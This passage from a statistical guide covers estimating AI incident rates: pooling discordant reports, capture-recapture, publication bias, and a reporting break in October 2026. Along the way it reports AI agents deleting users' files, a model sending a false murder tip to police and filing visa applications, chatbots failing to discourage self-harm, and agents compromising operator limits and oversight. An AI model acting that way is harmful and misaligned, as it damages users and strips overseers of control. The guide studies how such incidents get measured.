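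Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) showed this by simulation in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*. They took a real meta-analysis and artificially enlarged its studies. The estimates of τ² stayed the same on average, while I² rose to nearly 100%. For AI incidents, a company can draw on millions of sessions, so a high I² is almost inevitable.

Deeks and colleagues give a rough guide, with deliberately overlapping ranges, in which an I² of 30% to 60% may be moderate heterogeneity and 50% to 90% substantial. According to *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I2 in Meta‐Analysis*, the statisticians who developed I² never meant such ranges as rules for deciding whether to pool.

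### Intervals for the average and for the next source

The random-effects average is still 6.2 because the weights are still equal, but its standard error rises from 0.1 to √(1.205/4), or 0.55. Using the normal multiplier of 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 2.1 to 18, which is too narrow because it treats τ as known.

The Hartung-Knapp adjustment allows for the uncertainty in τ by estimating the standard error from the observed spread and using a *t*-distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. With four sources, the multiplier is 3.18 and the interval is 1.1 to 35. The standard errors are equal here, so the result is the same as an ordinary *t*-interval for the mean of four numbers.

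With two sources, the multiplier is 12.7 and the interval is usually too wide to use. If a few reports happen to agree closely, the adjustment may err in the other direction and give a narrower interval than the common-effect model. *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (2015) therefore recommends a modified version, especially when combining a few studies of unequal precision.

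All these intervals concern the average. A prediction interval estimates where the true rate of another, similar source would lie:

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average. The square root is 1.21 here, and the multiplier is 4.30 with *k* − 2 = 2 degrees of freedom. The interval therefore runs from about 0.03 to 1,100 per million, so a fifth coding agent might delete a wanted file as rarely as once in 30 million sessions or as often as once in 900.

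| Quantity | Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The one true rate | Common effect | 5.1 to 7.5 |
| Average of different true rates | Random effects, normal multiplier | 2.1 to 18 |
| Average of different true rates | Random effects, Hartung-Knapp | 1.1 to 35 |
| True rate of another source | Prediction, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.13 to 290 |
| True rate of another source | Prediction, 2 degrees of freedom | 0.03 to 1,100 |

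The last two rows differ only in their convention for degrees of freedom. *Effectiveness of current psychological interventions to improve emotion regulation in youth*, for example, uses *k* − 2, while Cochrane now uses *k* − 1. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals for five or more studies and warn that with fewer they can be misleadingly wide or narrow. Here the convention alone changes each end of the interval fourfold, which is a good reason to take neither interval literally.

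### What 6.2 is an average of

If the sources measured different things, the random-effects average describes the centre of a distribution of sources, not the rate for all sessions. Dividing the 100 cases by the 24.2 million sessions behind the four reports gives 4.1 per million, because this method weights each report by its sessions and Company A has many sessions and a low rate. If the two companies' products were the whole market, with 60% and 40% of sessions, and their reports were correct, the rate would be 2.4 per million.

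Averaging logarithms also gives a typical rate, which is lower than the mean when a few sources have very high rates. With a τ of 1.08, the mean would be e^(τ²/2), or 1.8, times the typical rate, which is 11 per million. A regulator estimating how many files agents delete nationwide needs a mean weighted by sessions, but may prefer the typical rate for describing what an ordinary product does.

These interpretations assume that the sources differ because the underlying rates differ. If the sources differ because of bias, the average is correct only when overestimates and underestimates cancel out, which Deeks and colleagues consider unlikely. It is very unlikely in the example, because the two companies have a known reason to miss cases and nobody has identified a matching reason for the survey and the audit to overcount.

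### Four sources say little about τ

Four reports give little information about the spread of true rates, so the interval for τ is wide. It contains the values of τ that would make the observed spread unsurprising. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 4.1. If τ were 0.59, 95% of sources would have true rates within a factor of about three of the centre, and if it were 4.1, that factor would be about 3,000. The reports rule out a τ of zero but little else. Small medical reviews have the same problem, and in one of Veroniki and McKenzie's examples the interval for τ² runs from zero to over 100.

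*The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* shows that I² is also unreliable with few sources. The paper cites a count of Cochrane reviews in which the median meta-analysis had only three studies.

A Bayesian analysis adds outside information about τ through a prior, a distribution that states how plausible each value was before the reports came in. A half-normal prior is the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. It favours small values of τ, and its scale determines how quickly larger ones become implausible. With a scale of 0.5, the analyst is 95% sure in advance that τ is below about 1, and with a scale of 1 that it is below about 2. This reference's own calculation for the four reports, with a flat prior on μ, gives:

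| Prior on τ | Middle estimate of τ afterwards | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.6 | 0.35 to 110 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 1.1 | 1.8 to 21.5 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 to 15 |

The data are the same in every row. Röver and colleagues consider a flat prior too cautious when there are few studies, and it doesn't work at all with two. They suggest priors whose density declines as τ grows, such as the half-normal. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016) found in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* that Bayesian intervals with plausible priors were a reasonable compromise between methods that gave extreme results.

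The prior for τ is hard to choose for AI incidents. Medical statisticians can base theirs on how much past trials disagreed, but nobody has a comparable collection of incident rates. The scale of 0.5 looks too small here, because τ for the four reports appears to be above that prior's 95% limit. An analyst should choose the prior before seeing the rates and also publish the result under a wider one. Röver and colleagues consider overestimating τ the less harmful mistake, since it widens the intervals.

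### Pooling the bias-adjusted rates

Part of the spread probably arises because the companies learn of deletions only from complaints. Correcting for an assumed detection rate of 40% raised their rates to 5 and 7.5 per million. Pooling these with the survey's 12 and the audit's 20, using equal weights and the Hartung-Knapp method, gives a rate of 9.7 per million, with an interval of 3.8 to 25. Weighting by precision instead, with the wider standard errors of the adjusted reports, gives 10.6, with an interval of 4.1 to 27, so the choice of weights matters little.

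Neither interval fully includes the uncertainty in the adjustment. The same detection rate applies to both companies, so if it is wrong, the adjusted rates from half of the reports shift in the same direction. The assessors' range for the detection rate was 20% to 80%.

| Companies' detection rate | Adjusted rates of A and B | Pooled rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 and 15 | 13.8 | 8.6 to 22 |
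| 40% | 5 and 7.5 | 9.7 | 3.8 to 25 |
| 80% | 2.5 and 3.75 | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |

The first row has the narrowest interval because assuming a detection rate of 20% happens to bring the companies' rates close to those from the survey and the audit, but this agreement is not evidence that the detection rate is 20%.

### How physicists treat discordant measurements

Physicists have the same problem with measurements of constants and particle properties, which often disagree by more than their stated errors. The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration that compiles recommended values, explains its procedure in the *Review of Particle Physics* (2024). It calculates the common-effect average and then multiplies the standard error by a scale factor:

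S = √[Q / (k − 1)]

In the running example S is √(90/3), or 5.5, and the standard error rises from 0.1 to 0.55, exactly as in the random-effects model. The collaboration reasons that at least one experiment has probably underestimated its error. Since it doesn't know which, it assumes they all did by the same factor.

A scale factor of 5.5 is large even for discordant data. *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics* (2007) counted 64 Particle Data Group tables with three or more measurements, and half of them had adjusted errors, with an average factor of 2.0. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) gives a factor of 3.6 for 16 measurements of the gravitational constant, which are notoriously inconsistent. Q/(k − 1) is 30 for the four reports. The Particle Data Group scales the error when this ratio is moderately above 1. When it is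 very large, the group may replace the calculated error with an educated guess or decline to use the average.

Metrology, the science of measurement, has an alternative called dark uncertainty. This is an additional error, the same size for every measurement, that accounts for disagreement the stated errors don't explain. It is the same quantity as τ, and metrologists estimate it with the same random-effects model.

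The scale-factor method multiplies the errors and the random-effects method adds to them. They give the same standard error in the example only because all four reports are equally precise. Suppose Company A had found 400 cases at the same rate of 2 per million, so that its standard error was 0.05. The scale-factor method would give an average of 2.5, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 5.2. Company A would still dominate this average, because multiplying all the errors by the same number leaves the weights unchanged. The random-effects average would be 6.1, with an interval of 1.1 to 35.

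A scale factor suits instruments whose makers all understate their errors by the same proportion. An additive error, called dark uncertainty, suits sources with flaws that more data won't fix. Dark uncertainty is the better model for incident reports, because a company that misses 60% of deletions misses the same share whether it has 25 complaints or 400. It is also the safer choice when the analyst is unsure which model is right. *Bayesian model selection* (2021) describes simulations in which the random-effects model, which uses an additive error, still estimated the average well when the multiplicative, or scale-factor, model was true. The multiplicative model could be unreliable when the random-effects model was true. *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors* (2020) also criticises the rule that the central value must stay unchanged, and proposes a hierarchical model instead.

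The multiplicative method remains common because it is simple. *171Yb Reference Data* (2025), a compilation of values for an isotope of ytterbium, uses it under its older name, the Birge ratio. Whenever the ratio exceeds 1, the compilation prints it beside the average so that readers can see where the measurements disagree. Publishers of AI incident rates could easily do the same.

Neither method can detect an error that all the sources share. For this reason, *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), which applies the random-effects model to conflicting measurements in semiconductor manufacturing, calls its estimate of dark uncertainty a lower bound.

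The Particle Data Group puts more effort into deciding which measurements to include than into averaging them. It cites work by the physicist Barry Taylor, who compared several averaging methods and concluded that the choice of method mattered less than the choice of data. Taylor also found that it was not unusual for the main body of measurements to be wrong and the outliers right. Two of the four reports of deleted files come from companies. If three more companies published rates near 2, the audit would look like an outlier, but it might still be the most accurate report.

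### Several results from one source

A source that publishes several results can dominate an average. Suppose Company A splits its report into six monthly ones, each with a rate of 2 per million. An analyst who pools all nine figures with equal weights gets 3.3 instead of 6.2, and a standard error of 0.30 instead of 0.55. The split gives the company more influence and makes the estimate look more precise without adding any information.

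The simplest remedy is to average each source's results first, which *171Yb Reference Data* does before comparing publications. This loses information when the results differ in some interesting way, for instance by type of agent. Robust variance estimation, which Larry Hedges, Elizabeth Tipton and Matthew Johnson introduced to meta-analysis in 2010, keeps the results separate but calculates the standard error from whole sources:

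variance of the average = Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ)² / (Σⱼ Σᵢ wᵢⱼ)²

Here eᵢⱼ is the difference between result *i* from source *j* and the average. The formula adds up these differences within each source, then squares the sum. If Company A's six results all lie below the average, their differences add up and increase the variance, whereas independent errors would partly cancel. The analyst doesn't need to know how strongly the results correlate.

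For the nine figures, the formula gives a standard error of 0.41, or 0.48 after a common correction for having only four sources. The average stays at 3.3 because the formula corrects the standard error but not the weights. Giving each monthly figure a sixth of a source's weight brings the average back to 6.2.

The method works best with dozens of sources. With four, even the corrected standard error is unreliable. If Companies A and B share a detection problem, they arguably form one group, which leaves only three groups. Averaging within sources and using the Hartung-Knapp interval is then easier to defend.

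### When only some rates get published

Even a correctly calculated average of the published rates can be wrong if publication depends on the result. A company has more reason to publish how often its agent deletes files when the rate is low, while auditors and campaigners may prefer to publish high rates. These tendencies won't necessarily cancel out.

A selection model has one part for how the rates vary and another for how likely each rate is to reach the public. The distribution of published rates is then proportional to

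(how common a rate is) × (chance that a source with that rate publishes it)

Suppose the typical rate across many companies is 6.2 per million and the log rates have a standard deviation of 1.1. If companies with above-average rates publish a quarter as often as the others, the published rates will average 3.6. If they publish half as often, the average will be 4.6. An analyst who knew the ratio could work back from the published average to the typical rate.

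In medicine, the chance of publication in such models usually depends on whether a result was statistically significant. With many studies, analysts can estimate that chance from a shortage of results that just miss significance. A company's incident rate has no such threshold, and four reports would be too few to detect one. Jack Vevea and Carol Woods proposed in 2005 that analysts with few studies should assume several patterns of selection instead of estimating one, and see how far each moves the average. Analysts can do the same for incidents, and a list of companies that track deletions but publish nothing would help them choose the patterns.

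The funnel plot, a more familiar check, shows each study's result against its standard error. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. A missing corner suggests that small studies with unwelcome results went unpublished. Cochrane advises against testing a funnel for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies. In the running example, all four reports have a standard error of 0.2, so the points lie in a straight line and don't form a funnel.

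Funnel plots can also mislead when there are many incident rates. Among companies with equal numbers of sessions, those with low rates have few cases and therefore large standard errors, so the plot will be lopsided even if every company publishes its rate.

If small sources give systematically different results, the random-effects model increases the distortion because it gives them more weight than the common-effect model does. In that case, Deeks and colleagues consider both models problematic and suggest presenting both results or neither, or testing how the estimate changes without the small studies.

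### Why quality scores make poor weights

Weighting reports by a quality rating from 1 to 10 doesn't correct their biases. If four companies each detect 40% of deletions, every weighted average of their rates will be 60% too low. When the reports have different biases, the weights move the average toward the higher-rated reports by an amount unrelated to the size of any report's error.

The scores are also arbitrary. Peter Jüni and colleagues showed this in 1999 by applying 25 published quality scales to the same 17 trials of a newer drug for preventing blood clots. On some scales, only the trials rated low-quality showed that the drug was better than the older treatment, while on others only those rated high-quality did. A single score adds up unrelated features, such as a clear definition and a large sample, and an analyst can get a preferred answer by choosing how many points each feature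 earns.

It is better to estimate the direction and size of each flaw, as in the adjustment of the two companies' rates, or to repeat the analysis without the doubtful reports. The survey and the audit alone give 15.5 per million, and the two companies alone give 2.4. A reader learns more from these two figures than from a weighted average between them.

### Cochrane's grounds for not pooling

Deeks and colleagues require reviewers to pool only studies that are similar enough to give a meaningful answer. They accept combining apples and oranges if the question is about fruit. An average over different coding agents is reasonable when the question is about coding agents in general, but not when a customer is choosing between Company A's agent and Company B's.

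They also advise against quoting an average when results vary considerably, particularly when the studies disagree about the direction of an effect. A rate has no direction, but reports can disagree in a similar way about whether it reaches a decision threshold. If a regulator would act at 10 per million, two of the reports give rates high enough for action and two do not, and an average of 6.2 hides that disagreement.

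Before giving up on pooling, analysts should check for mistakes, since a wrongly entered standard error can create heterogeneity by itself. They can then look for an explanation of any heterogeneity that remains. Separating reports based on complaints from those based on surveys or logs accounts for 85 of the 90 points of Q, but any split that put the two lowest rates in one group would account for as much. Deeks and colleagues treat explanations devised after seeing the results as hypotheses. They also discourage using meta-regression, which relates studies' results to their characteristics, when there are fewer than ten studies.

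The split by complaints is better supported than most such explanations, because the companies' dependence on complaints was a reason to expect low rates regardless of the figures. Until an auditor has tested this explanation against the companies' own logs, it is better under Cochrane's criteria to show the four rates side by side, each with its interval and method.

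## Estimating incidents that nobody reported

Averaging reports cannot recover an incident that appears in none of them. To estimate how many incidents are missing, an analyst must either know how often incidents fail to reach a database or have a second source that contains incidents the first one missed.

### Where incidents drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel. An incident must pass five stages and then meet the database's definition of an incident.

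| Stage | What has to happen | Incidents that often drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | Slow, diffuse harm, such as a credit model that penalises certain postcodes |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI as the cause | Harm that looks like human error, such as an invented fact in a colleague's memo |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | Conversations that nobody saved |
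| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | Faults that a company finds in its own tests |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Stories in languages or outlets that the database doesn't cover |

The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 was nearly lost at the first stage because a spam filter caught it. Anthropic detected it only in late September, through a review of old transcripts, and told the police in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Without that review, probably nobody would have known about the incident.

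Incident databases rarely record some kinds of harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents from two hand-edited databases. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over years, such as the loss of critical thinking, rarely appear. Employees and students may hide their use of AI, and companies have little reason to publish problems from the design stage. Deepfake impersonations may be overreported because they are sensational and easy to understand. Li and colleagues found malicious use in 198 of the 499 incidents, but this doesn't mean it causes 40% of the harm.

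Some incidents are lost at each stage of reporting, and the losses multiply. Suppose coding agents delete wanted files in 1,000 sessions. Developers notice 500 of these deletions and blame the agent for 300. A log or screenshot survives for 240, developers report 48 online, and a database records 24. Each entry then represents about 42 incidents. An analyst who knew all five probabilities could work back from 24 to 1,000. If each probability could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the errors were independent, the 95% range for the total would be about 400 to 2,500.

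Surveys can sometimes measure the share of victims who report an incident. Mengesha and colleagues cite research based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints of cryptocurrency-investment fraud in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025. At roughly that rate, these complaints would imply around 850,000 and 1.24 million victims. But the surveys are old, and nobody knows how many of these frauds used deepfakes, so Mengesha and colleagues decline to classify the trend in deepfake scams.

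### Capture-recapture with two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch carries marks. Epidemiologists apply the same idea to overlapping lists of patients.

Suppose list A has 60 incidents, list B has 80, and 20 are on both. List B caught a third of A's incidents. If it caught a third of all incidents, its 80 are a third of the total, which is therefore 240:

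total = (number on A × number on B) / number on both

Together, the lists contain 120 different incidents, so another 120 are missing from both. Chance variation alone gives the total a 95% range of about 185 to 340.

This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on B is no more likely to be on A than any other incident is. The odds ratio measures departures from independence. It divides the odds of being on A for incidents on B by the same odds for incidents not on B. The number missing from both lists is

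odds ratio × (number only on A × number only on B) / number on both

or 120 times the odds ratio here. An odds ratio of 3 gives 360 missing incidents and a total of 480, while 0.5 gives 60 missing and a total of 180. The two lists can't reveal the odds ratio, because calculating it requires the number of incidents on neither.

Databases that depend on the same news have an odds ratio above 1, so the simple estimate will tend to be too low. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. Differences in how visible incidents are have the same effect, even if the databases share no sources. Suppose 100 prominent incidents each have a 50% chance of appearing on each list, and 900 obscure ones each have a 5% chance. Each list would contain about 95 incidents, and about 27 would be on both. The formula gives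 331 incidents, about a third of the true 1,000.

The odds ratio can be below 1 when being on one list makes an incident less likely to be on the other. For example, if companies settle complaints on condition that the victim doesn't talk to journalists, a list of settlements and a list of news stories will overlap less than independent lists would.

Matching errors can distort the estimate as much as dependence can. Overlooking five of the 20 matches raises the estimate from 240 to 320, and wrongly matching five extra pairs lowers it to 192. False reports also inflate the estimate. If 20 of B's incidents never happened and none of them is on A, the correct calculation is 60 × 60 / 20, or 180. The OECD's monitor would also be hard to match because it groups articles within a four-day window, so a later article about the same event can create a second entry.

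Mengesha and colleagues cite capture-recapture but don't apply it, and judging by their counts, it could do little to answer a narrow question. For 2025 they found six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts linked to chatbots in the AI Incident Database. After removing duplicates and general articles, they found three such cases in the OECD's monitor. They don't report how many cases appeared in both. One shared case would imply a total of 18, two would imply nine, and three would imply six.

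### Repeated reports and longer lists

In 1987 the statistician Anne Chao derived a lower limit that allows some incidents to be much more visible than others. It uses the number of incidents with exactly one report (f₁) and exactly two (f₂):

number with no report ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose each incident receives independent reports, and their number follows a Poisson distribution with a mean λ that can differ between incidents. The expected shares of incidents with no, one and two reports are then the averages of e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2 across incidents. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the second average is at most twice the product of the other two. The expected share of unreported incidents is therefore at least the square of the expected share with one report, divided by twice the expected share with two. It equals this limit only if all incidents have the same λ.

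If 90 incidents have one report, 30 have two and 20 have more, at least 135 have none, and the total is at least 275. The number of incidents with one report (f₁) is the least reliable input, because false reports usually have no second source. If 30 of the 90 were false, the lower limits would fall to 60 unreported incidents and 170 in total. News articles that copy one another also violate the assumption that reports are independent, but this usually makes the lower limit too low.

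A third list gives some information about dependence. Suppose list C comes from insurance claims and has 73 incidents.

| | On A and B | Only on A | Only on B | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On C | 8 | 10 | 15 | 40 |
| Not on C | 12 | 30 | 45 | unknown |

Analysts usually fit log-linear models to such tables. These models express the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of effects for single lists and combinations of lists. One model assumes that list C is independent of the other two. List C includes 33 of the 120 incidents on A or B, or 27.5%. Under the independence assumption, it also includes about 27.5% of all incidents, so its 73 incidents give an estimated total of 73/0.275, or about 265.

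Another model allows every pair of lists to be dependent, but assumes that A and B have the same odds ratio in both rows. In the top row, that ratio is (8 × 40)/(10 × 15), or 2.1. Applying it to the bottom row gives 240 missing incidents and a total of 400, with a 95% range of about 220 to 1,100. The first model fits the seven known counts acceptably, and the second fits them perfectly because it has as many parameters as there are counts. The known counts can't settle the choice between 265 and 400, which depends on the incidents missing from every list.

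Statisticians disagree about whether such models are good enough for hidden populations. In 2014 Bernard Silverman used them to estimate that the United Kingdom had 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery, based on lists of 2,744 potential victims. John Whitehead and colleagues later argued that the method was unreliable for this purpose. When few cases appear on more than one list, the estimate can depend on a handful of matches. Agencies also refer victims to one another, which creates overlap unrelated to the number of victims. Still, treating the recorded cases as the total requires a worse assumption, that no cases went unrecorded.

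The difficulty is greatest for AI incidents that have no chance of appearing on any list. A developer who never notices a missing file won't post about it, complain or make a claim. Capture-recapture can't count such cases, so its total is best read as the number of incidents that could have been reported.

### Chatbots and self-harm

When a harm is common and private, it may be better to start the estimate from how much people use the system than from reports. Mengesha and colleagues did this for chatbot conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked, in the SORT format, how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 included a response that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

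Incident databases could not answer the question. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six described individual cases, three reported safety tests and three were general accounts. Nearly all of the estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms for 2025 came from two of the general accounts, one about an OpenAI statement on users who show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about harmful chatbot characters. The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After cleaning, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

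The framework ranks evidence in four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, tier 2 combines partial sources, tier 3 relies on ranges given by experts, and tier 4 is a decision not to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues found no tier 1 source for these conversations, so they combined the following figures.

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users worldwide | 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025, about 850 million in December 2025 |
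| Share of ChatGPT users in the US | About 18% |
| ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms | About 75%, falling to 60% |
| Weekly users whose conversations explicitly indicate suicidal planning or intent | About 0.15% |
| Undesired responses in such conversations | About 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October |

For January 2024, 18% of 140 million, divided by 75%, gives 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots. About 50,000 of them (0.15%) had a relevant conversation each week. Repeating this calculation for each month gives the exposure, and multiplying that by the share of undesired responses gives the harm.

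| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" because use grew while harm per use fell. "Escalating" would mean both grew. They assumed a 95% probability that each harm estimate was within a factor of 2 of the truth, and the same probability that each exposure estimate was within a factor of 1.5. Their classifier gave weights of 58.6% to mitigating, 9.8% to escalating and 31.6% to unclassifiable.

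Under the same assumptions, harm per conversation fell in about 82% of simulated outcomes, rose in about 14% and stayed roughly level in the rest. The classifier subtracts the 14% from the 82%, treats only the remaining 68% as classifiable, and divides that between the two patterns. The 58.6% is a weight produced by this rule, not the probability that harm per conversation fell. The rule is deliberately cautious, and anyone who quotes the weights should explain it.

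The classifier also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, which is wrong here because harm was calculated from exposure. If the true figure for suicidal planning were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, both would double and their ratio would stay the same. The finding that conversations became safer therefore depends almost entirely on the shares of undesired responses. OpenAI measured these shares on "challenging" conversations, so they may overstate the problem in ordinary ones. If ordinary conversations produced undesired responses a tenth as often throughout, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, but the trend would not change.

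Annual totals hide a fall in harmful conversations in the second half of 2025. The same figures imply about 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024, about 650,000 in July 2025 and about 130,000 again in December 2025. The 2025 total is higher than the 2024 total mainly because of the first seven months of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

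### Does one company's figure hold for all?

The estimate assumes that users of other chatbots discuss suicide as often as ChatGPT users do and get responses of the same quality. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. They also note that companion platforms such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers and that their chatbots tend to agree with users. As ChatGPT's share of traffic falls, any error in extending its figures to other platforms affects the estimate more.

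A weighted average can test the assumption:

overall undesired share = *w* × OpenAI's share + (1 − *w*) × the others' share

Here *w* is the proportion of relevant conversations that take place on ChatGPT. The table assumes that ChatGPT had 75% of users in 2024 and 65% in 2025.

| Assumption about other companies | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as OpenAI | 60% | 33% |
| No improvement, 60% undesired in both years | 60% | 43% |
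| 60% undesired in 2024, every response undesired in 2025 | 60% | 57% |
| Three times as many relevant conversations per user, undesired share up from 30% to 60% | 45% | 50% |

The direction of the trend stays the same under the first three assumptions, including an absurdly pessimistic one. It reverses in the last row, where other chatbots start out better than ChatGPT, get worse and attract more vulnerable users. OpenAI's data doesn't rule this out. The level is less certain than the direction, since the second row gives 5.1 million harmful conversations in 2025 instead of 4 million.

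### Adjusting for exposure when reporting is compulsory

Data on self-driving cars is better because US law has required certain companies to report crashes since 2021. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles.

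The mileage is the weaker half of this calculation. Waymo published its own mileage, and to scale this up to the whole industry, Mengesha and colleagues averaged two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. The share of crash reports is a poor measure of mileage unless Waymo's cars crash as often as other companies' do. The 2025 rate is about 4.4 using only the 49% and about 7.5 using only the 68%. Both are below 9.4, so the conclusion holds with either estimate.

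A denominator must cover the same activity as the incident count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies' spending on advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025. The AI Incident Database recorded 55% more incidents for 2025 than for 2024, so incidents per dollar apparently fell by about 60%. But many of the incidents are deepfakes and scams, which don't require corporate spending, so this ratio reveals little about the safety of either corporate or other uses of AI.

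### When trends are safer than levels

If the reporting probability is 2% in two successive years, a rise from 100 to 150 reports means that incidents rose from 5,000 to 7,500. If it is 10% in both, they rose from 1,000 to 1,500. The increase is 50% either way. In general,

change in reports = change in incidents × change in reporting probability

where each change is a ratio of the later period to the earlier one.

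Publicity can alter the last factor. After news of a lawsuit over a chatbot, families may recognise a cause they would have missed before, and editors may look for similar cases. New detection tools also alter it. A company that starts scanning its logs automatically will find incidents that were already happening, and a better classifier could raise a count such as the Loss of Control Observatory's.

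A trend in reports can mislead even if the reporting probability for each type of incident stays constant. Suppose databases capture 10% of deepfake scams and 1% of cases of bad medical advice. In the first year, 1,000 scams and 9,000 cases of bad advice produce 190 reports. The next year, scams double and cases of bad advice halve. Total incidents fall by 35%, but reports rise by 29% to 245. Estimating each type separately avoids this problem.

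Late additions can also create a false decline at the end of a series, so a fair comparison uses counts of the same age. For example, 2024's total as of January 2025 can be compared with 2025's total as of January 2026.

### The break of October 2026

New legal or political duties can change several stages of reporting at once. In early September 2026, the US government's plan for overseeing advanced AI had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 9 October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported the new demand that companies disclose incidents. A week later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*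 (NIST, 2026).

Developers that follow the guidance will monitor their AI agents, preserve evidence, and notify the government and affected parties. As a result, they will detect, record and disclose more incidents, and their counts could rise sharply after October even if their agents behave no worse. Counts could also fall if companies write down less for fear of lawsuits.

The guidance also introduces a new unit to count, the "control incident", which NIST defines as a significant action that an AI agent takes without instruction and that compromises its operator's limits or human oversight. Hoefer notes that such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Many control incidents would therefore not meet the AI Incident Database's definition, which requires an alleged harm or near harm. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that control incidents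 exclude actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A database of harms would still include those actions if they hurt someone.

An analyst should therefore mark October 2026 as a break and avoid fitting one trend across it. The analyst can link the two series by classifying new cases under both the old and new definitions for a few months. If 40 of 100 new cases also meet the old definition, multiplying the new counts by 0.4 continues the old series. The 95% range for that factor is about 0.3 to 0.5.

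This corrects for the definition but not for companies' greater willingness to disclose. To correct for that, the analyst needs a series of reports that the duty to disclose didn't affect, such as users' posts about the same behaviour. If company disclosures quadrupled while those posts rose by half, the duty would have multiplied disclosures by about 2.7. This assumes that the true incidents behind both series grew at the same rate and that publicity didn't also encourage users to post.

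A clearly marked break may not separate the old data from the new, because later disclosures can include earlier incidents. Anthropic's disclosure in October 2026 included visa applications that a model had filed in May and August. If other companies now search their archives, counts for the months before the break will also rise. Recording both the date of each event and the date of its disclosure at least makes these additions visible.

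### Bounds without a guess about the missing cases

The economist Charles Manski developed a method for data with missing outcomes. The analyst first finds the range of estimates consistent with the data, without assuming anything about the missing part, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest applying such bounds across incident databases.

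In the running example, outside auditors found 25 deletions in 1.25 million logged sessions. Suppose the same teams had another 50,000 sessions whose logs are missing, and we want to estimate the number of deletions in all 1.3 million. Anywhere from none to all of the missing sessions could have included a deletion.

| Assumption about the sessions without logs | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|
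| None | 25 to 50,025 |
| At least as risky as the logged ones | 26 to 50,025 |
| Between 1 and 100 times as risky | 26 to 125 |
| Between 1 and 10 times as risky | 26 to 35 |
| Equally risky | 26 |

The logged rate is 20 deletions per million sessions, so the 50,000 sessions without logs would add one deletion if they were equally risky and ten if they were ten times as risky. Deletions are so rare that missing logs for only 4% of sessions make the upper limit useless unless we assume how much riskier those sessions could be. That assumption needs a reason. A factor of 10 is generous if logs go missing at random, but even 100 may be too low if an agent that deletes files sometimes deletes its own log.

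The lower limit is 19 deletions per million sessions (25 in 1.3 million), whatever the missing logs contained. If a regulator would act at 10 per million, these teams are above the threshold, as long as the auditors classified the 25 cases correctly.

The same method applies to the two lists of 60 and 80 incidents. Without an assumption about dependence, we can conclude only that there were at least 120 incidents. If the lists share news sources, so that the odds ratio is at least 1, there were at least 240. An upper limit requires a further assumption. If the odds ratio is also no more than 3, there were at most 480.

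## Deciding whether to give one number, a range or no number

An estimator may finish with several possible answers, such as four separate rates, a pooled average and a lower limit. Four questions help the estimator decide what to publish. It is best to ask them in this order, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

1. Do the reports address one target quantity? If they don't, publish separate estimates side by side.
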